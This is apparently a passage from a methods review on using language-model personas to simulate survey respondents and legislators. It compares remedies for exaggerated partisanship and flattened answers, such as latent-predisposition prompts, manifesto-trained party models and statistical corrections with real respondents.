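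The higher temperature lowered the correlation error from 1.65 to 1.48. To test whether this improvement was real, Bang and colleagues made the answers of four types of persona about as consistent as people's. The errors rose to between 2.24 and 2.54, as one would expect if noise had made the personas seem less alike than they were.

### Longer life stories

Unlike noise, a life story could in principle supply stable differences. Kang and colleagues generated roughly 41,000 life stories by having models without assistant training answer open questions from an American oral-history project, as if in an interview. A second model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones or drifted into irrelevant text such as computer code. The researchers then had a model fill in a demographic questionnaire for each story and matched the stories to real survey respondents.

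Here short profiles had produced partisans who were too mild about each other, the opposite of the usual error. With the long stories, supporters and opponents rated a party 0.70 to 1.32 points apart across five models, closer to the real gap of 1.6 but still too small. The stories also corrected some exaggeration. In a survey about how prejudiced each party thinks the other is, one Qwen model's error-prone Republicans overestimated by 4.50 points with a short profile and 1.06 with a long story, compared with 1.18 for real people.

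The published effect sizes imply a standard deviation of 0.60 to 1.02 for the simulated party ratings, compared with 0.71 to 0.74 for people, so spread was not the main problem. A single round of answers cannot show how much of the variation in the simulated ratings is noise.

Lengthening the average story from 598 to 2,107 words, by asking ten interview questions instead of one, brought the answers closer to the real distribution. Rejecting inconsistent passages reduced the remaining distance by 41% for Democratic personas and 54% for Republican ones.

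These results look better than Bang and colleagues' results for life stories, but the two studies are hard to compare. Bang and colleagues used shorter stories and generated them with assistant models, because the versions without assistant training were not available. Assistant training may have removed some of the variety the stories were meant to provide. Asking Kang and colleagues' personas the same questions twice would resolve much of this uncertainty.

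### Removing statements from the persona

Deleting partisan statements from a persona can also reduce exaggeration. Michailidis and colleagues deleted them in stages to see which ones mattered, starting with the lists of loves and hates, then the party, and then the past vote. They compared the results with one survey and two studies of real Twitter networks.

With the full persona, the difference in warmth towards the two parties was 15 points larger than in the survey. Removing the love and hate lists brought it down to the survey's value but did not change judgements of character. The personas still almost always called their own side honest and the other side selfish until the researchers removed the party from the personas as well.

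By then, the difference in warmth was already too small. Republican personas followed opponents on the simulated network at about the real rate once the lists and the party were removed, while Democratic personas reached it only after their past vote was removed too. In the questionnaire, personas without any of the three statements exceeded the real rate, with 46% of Democrats willing to follow a member of the other party, compared with the 33% of liberal Twitter users who followed conservatives.

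No version of the persona matched all the benchmarks. The Twitter figures are imperfect targets because one study covered people who follow politicians and the other covered legislators. Still, a researcher who checked only warmth would have stopped after the first removal and kept personas that expressed contempt for the other party's character.

A small experiment with soccer supports the idea that models give every statement in a persona too much weight. The researchers told half the personas that they loved soccer and half that they hated it. As the researchers removed political statements, the network divided more along soccer lines, though never as sharply as it had along party lines. Deleting a statement may therefore shift some of its influence to the statements that remain.

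### Giving each persona stable departures from the party line

Bang and colleagues tried to add the missing differences directly. Their method, Latent-Predisposition Personas, starts with the same short profile as the plain personas and then follows five steps.

The method randomly makes 25% of personas highly engaged in politics, 35% moderately and 40% barely. A sentence in the prompt describes each persona's level.

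**Values.** It then randomly sets how important six values, such as tradition, security and personal success, are to the persona. Each value is equally likely to be "not very", "somewhat" or "very" important. The values give a persona's opinions a common source other than party.

**Departures from the party line.** For each issue, the method draws a number z from a standard normal distribution. The persona agrees with its party if z is within 0.4k of zero, departs "somewhat" if it is within 1.2k, and departs "noticeably" beyond that. The value of k depends on the persona's engagement. It is 0.6 for barely engaged personas, who agree with their party on 19% of issues, and 1.6 for moderately engaged ones, who agree on 48%. Highly engaged personas never depart, in line with Converse's findings.

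The model usually spreads probability too evenly across the answers, so the same persona too often gives different answers to the same question. **Sharpening** raises each probability to the power 1/0.15, or about 6.7, and rescales them to add up to 1. A 60–40 split becomes about 94–6, and the chance that two answers agree rises from 52% to 88%.

**Calibration.** Finally, the method adjusts the answers to match published survey totals, either for everyone or for each party. If nine of ten simulated Republicans are certain to favour a policy but only 70% of real Republicans favour it, calibration changes two in every nine favourable answers to unfavourable ones. The total is now right, but each of the nine identical personas has a 78% chance of favouring the policy, so their answers are partly random. Calibration cannot make the personas distinct, so they need stable differences before it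 starts.

The table compares correlation errors after calibration to party totals, with every method set to be 90% as reliable as real respondents. This removes the advantage of random answers.

| Survey and model | Human floor | Latent predispositions | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, Qwen | 1.10 | 1.65 | 2.15 |
| Online workers, Gemma | 1.10 | 1.70 | 2.16 |
| General Social Survey, Qwen | 0.72 | 1.11 | 1.36 |
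| General Social Survey, Gemma | 0.72 | 0.95 | 1.39 |
| Federal spending, Qwen | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Federal spending, Gemma | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

The method has the smallest error in all six rows, although its lead in the last row could be due to chance. Its errors are still well above the floor, and on federal spending they are about twice the floor.

Calibration to party totals fixes the party means by construction, so calibration to overall totals alone is a better test of whether the method corrects exaggerated party differences. With only overall totals, the method reduced Qwen's party gap among the online workers from 1.60 to 1.12 times the real gap. On the other two surveys it overcorrected, leaving gaps only about two-thirds as wide as the real ones.

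Most of the improvement came from the departures. Without them, Qwen's correlation error on the first survey rose from 1.68 to 1.85 and Gemma's from 1.84 to 2.36. Replacing all the political additions with hobbies and daily routines raised Qwen's error to 2.10, so a longer prompt alone does not explain the improvement. Including values improved Qwen's results and slightly worsened Gemma's.

The method also made personas less easily swayed. News items moved the answers of Qwen's personas by 0.39 standard deviations, down from 0.64 but still about four times the effect on real people.

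The method has limited application because a persona departs from its party only on issues that the prompt names. When Bang and colleagues named three of the five issues, answers on the other two correlated with the rest as strongly as they did for plain personas. The model follows the listed exceptions but does not infer that it is playing an independent-minded person.

GPT-6.1 Sol applied each departure to every question on the issue, which made answers within an issue about twice as strongly correlated as they should be. With overall totals, the method still reduced the model's correlation error from 3.91 to 2.47. With party totals, the simple reminder about mixed views gave a lower error than the method (1.91 against 2.22). Sharpening was not possible with this model because OpenAI did not expose its probabilities.

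### Training a model on a party's manifesto

Prompting does not change the model, so its tendency towards agreement remains. *Digital Pantheon* (Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, 2026) instead trained a separate version of Gemma 3 for each party in the coalition talks that followed the 2019 Flemish election.

A model first turned each party's manifesto into questions a citizen might ask. It paired each question with an answer in the party's voice and a rejected answer that was neutral or came from an opposing ideology. The first stage of training taught Gemma to write the party's answers, and the second taught it to prefer them to the rejected ones. During the talks, each party's model could look up passages from its own manifesto. The model for the largest party, the nationalist N-VA, acted as broker and drafted an agreement on 22 policy areas over four rounds.

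Van Mulders and colleagues had another model, Qwen3.6, check the result by tracing each provision of the agreement back to the manifestos and then comparing it with the agreement the real parties signed. They ran the talks three times.

| Origin of provision | Share of provisions | Present in real agreement | Partly present | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept from a manifesto | 43.7% | 13.9% | 38.9% | 47.2% |
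| Weakened from a manifesto | 13.7% | 4.5% | 42.3% | 53.2% |
| Combined from several manifestos | 13.7% | 14.2% | 44.7% | 41.1% |
| In a party's opening position but not its manifesto | 6.8% | 5.6% | 35.2% | 59.2% |
| Invented during the talks | 22.1% | 4.0% | 20.7% | 75.4% |

Overall, 9.9% of the simulated provisions appeared in the real agreement and 35.9% partly appeared. Tracing provisions to the manifestos flags unreliable provisions before any real agreement exists. For example, a simulated pledge to spend 1.15% of national income on education had no source in any manifesto and did not appear in the real agreement.

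Van Mulders and colleagues did not run the same talks with untrained models, so it is unknown whether training made the parties' positions more accurate. Human experts did not check Qwen's labels. A useful baseline would be how often random promises from the winning parties' manifestos match the real agreement, since some would. The agreement was also public years before Gemma 3 was released, so the model's training data may have included it.

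The training could make extremity worse. Its second stage penalises neutral answers, and the researchers wanted combative partisans who would not give in. A party that is moderate on some issue might sound more certain in the simulation than in its manifesto. Because one model represents each party, the simulation also cannot show disagreement within a party, such as its left wing rejecting a deal that its leaders accept.

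### Correcting the estimate with real answers

Researchers can also leave the personas as they are and correct the number calculated from them. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, combined many simulated answers with 100 real ones. They simulated the 100 real respondents too, which showed how far off the model was for people whose answers they knew. The estimator is

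estimate = average of λŷ over all other personas + average of (y − λŷ) over the real respondents

where y is a real answer, ŷ is the simulated answer for the same person, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the simulation gets.

Suppose 80% of a large simulated sample supports a policy. Among the 100 real respondents, 60% support it, but 78% of their personas do. The estimate is 80 + (60 − 78) = 62% with λ at 1, and the real respondents' 60% with λ at 0.

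Krsteski and colleagues tested this on questions about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. Estimates from simulation alone differed from the true average by 35% to 86%, depending on how they prompted or trained the model. Correction reduced the error to between 2.8% and 5.4% when λ was chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible.

Almost all of that improvement came from the 100 people. The chosen λ averaged 0.15 for diet, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the simulated answers got little weight. On average over the three questions, adding them improved precision as much as having 1% to 7% more real respondents would have. Giving them full weight made the estimate less precise than using the 100 people's answers alone.

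The reason is that the personas' answers say little about how the matching people differ from each other. With a very large simulated sample and the best λ, the variance of the estimate is

(1 − r²) × variance from the real respondents alone

where r is the correlation between people's answers and their personas' answers. The largest gain in the study was 14%, which implies an r of only about 0.35. Restoring real differences between personas would therefore also make this correction more useful.

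The correction adjusts the group's average but leaves each simulated answer unchanged, so it doesn't reduce flattening. It can also increase the error for a subgroup. When Krsteski and colleagues shifted everyone's answers to match the corrected average for diet, the error fell for six of the seven subgroups they report but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women.

### Honest margins of error without new respondents

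Sometimes nobody has surveyed the group on the question. Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, show what happens if a researcher then treats simulated answers as real, using the simulated feelings towards political and social groups from the ChatGPT study of the American National Election Studies. The usual confidence intervals were narrow, badly off-centre and missed the true averages.

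More personas would not have helped. Suppose real voters rate a group at 48 on average, while simulated voters rate it at 60 with a standard deviation of 15. With 1,000 personas, the 95% interval is 59.1 to 60.9. With 100,000, it is 59.9 to 60.1. The interval measures only uncertainty about the model's average answer, so a larger sample estimates that average more precisely without bringing it closer to 48. Flattening narrows the interval further because it reduces the variation among simulated answers.

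Tan and Zrnic use old surveys to estimate the size of the error. For each of 33 earlier results, they compared the real average with a simulated one. They then widened and shifted the new interval by the range of those errors. If real averages had usually been between 18 points below and 2 points above the simulated ones, the interval in the example would become 41.1 to 62.9. That interval includes the true value, but it is so wide that a campaign might still decide to pay for a survey.

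The guarantee depends on the new question being like a random draw from the same pool as the old ones. Leakage could break this assumption. If the model was trained on the old surveys' published results, its errors on them will be smaller than on a new question, and the corrected interval will still be too narrow. Tan and Zrnic also prove that the guarantee weakens gradually as the old questions become less similar to the new one, and their method lets the researcher give more weight to the most similar questions.

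### Which remedies could work for legislators

None of these studies tried its remedy on individual legislators, and some of the remedies would need to change.

Using the latent-predisposition method unchanged could make simulated legislators less accurate. Nearly all legislators are highly engaged in politics, and the method gives highly engaged personas no departures from the party line, so it would simulate Susan Collins as a standard Republican. Assigning departures at random would be no better, because the wrong senator could end up dissenting on abortion.

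Each member's departures from the party line would have to come from the voting record. A researcher could compare the member's past votes with the party's on each issue and write the differences into the prompt. Collins's persona would then be "noticeably more liberal" than her party on abortion. Tests on later votes would show whether such a persona predicts more of the real defections than one with only a name and party. Models seem to ignore a member's independence on issues the prompt does not name, so the prompt would have to cover any issue that might come to a vote.

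Invented life stories make little sense for legislators, who have real ones, but the finding that consistency matters may also apply to profiles built from interviews and speeches. Researchers could also train a model on one member's speeches, but rejecting neutral answers would be a mistake if that member's real position is in the middle. Removing the party label is more useful as a test than as a correction, because legislators really do vote with their parties. If the simulated votes barely change without the label, the model has other information about the member. Having the model write out its reasoning is easy to combine with any of these methods, and it slightly improved one model's predictions of abstentions in the European Parliament.

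Tan and Zrnic's method may be the easiest to apply to roll-call votes. Each past roll call can serve as an old survey, with no sampling error. Suppose a simulation predicts four Republican defections on a bill. If the real number on similar bills was usually between 2 fewer and 15 more than predicted, the forecast becomes 2 to 19 defections. The past votes should be more recent than the model's training data, and a change of majority or leadership would make them a poorer guide. A party leader could use the forecast to judge how safe the vote is, but not to decide which members to call.
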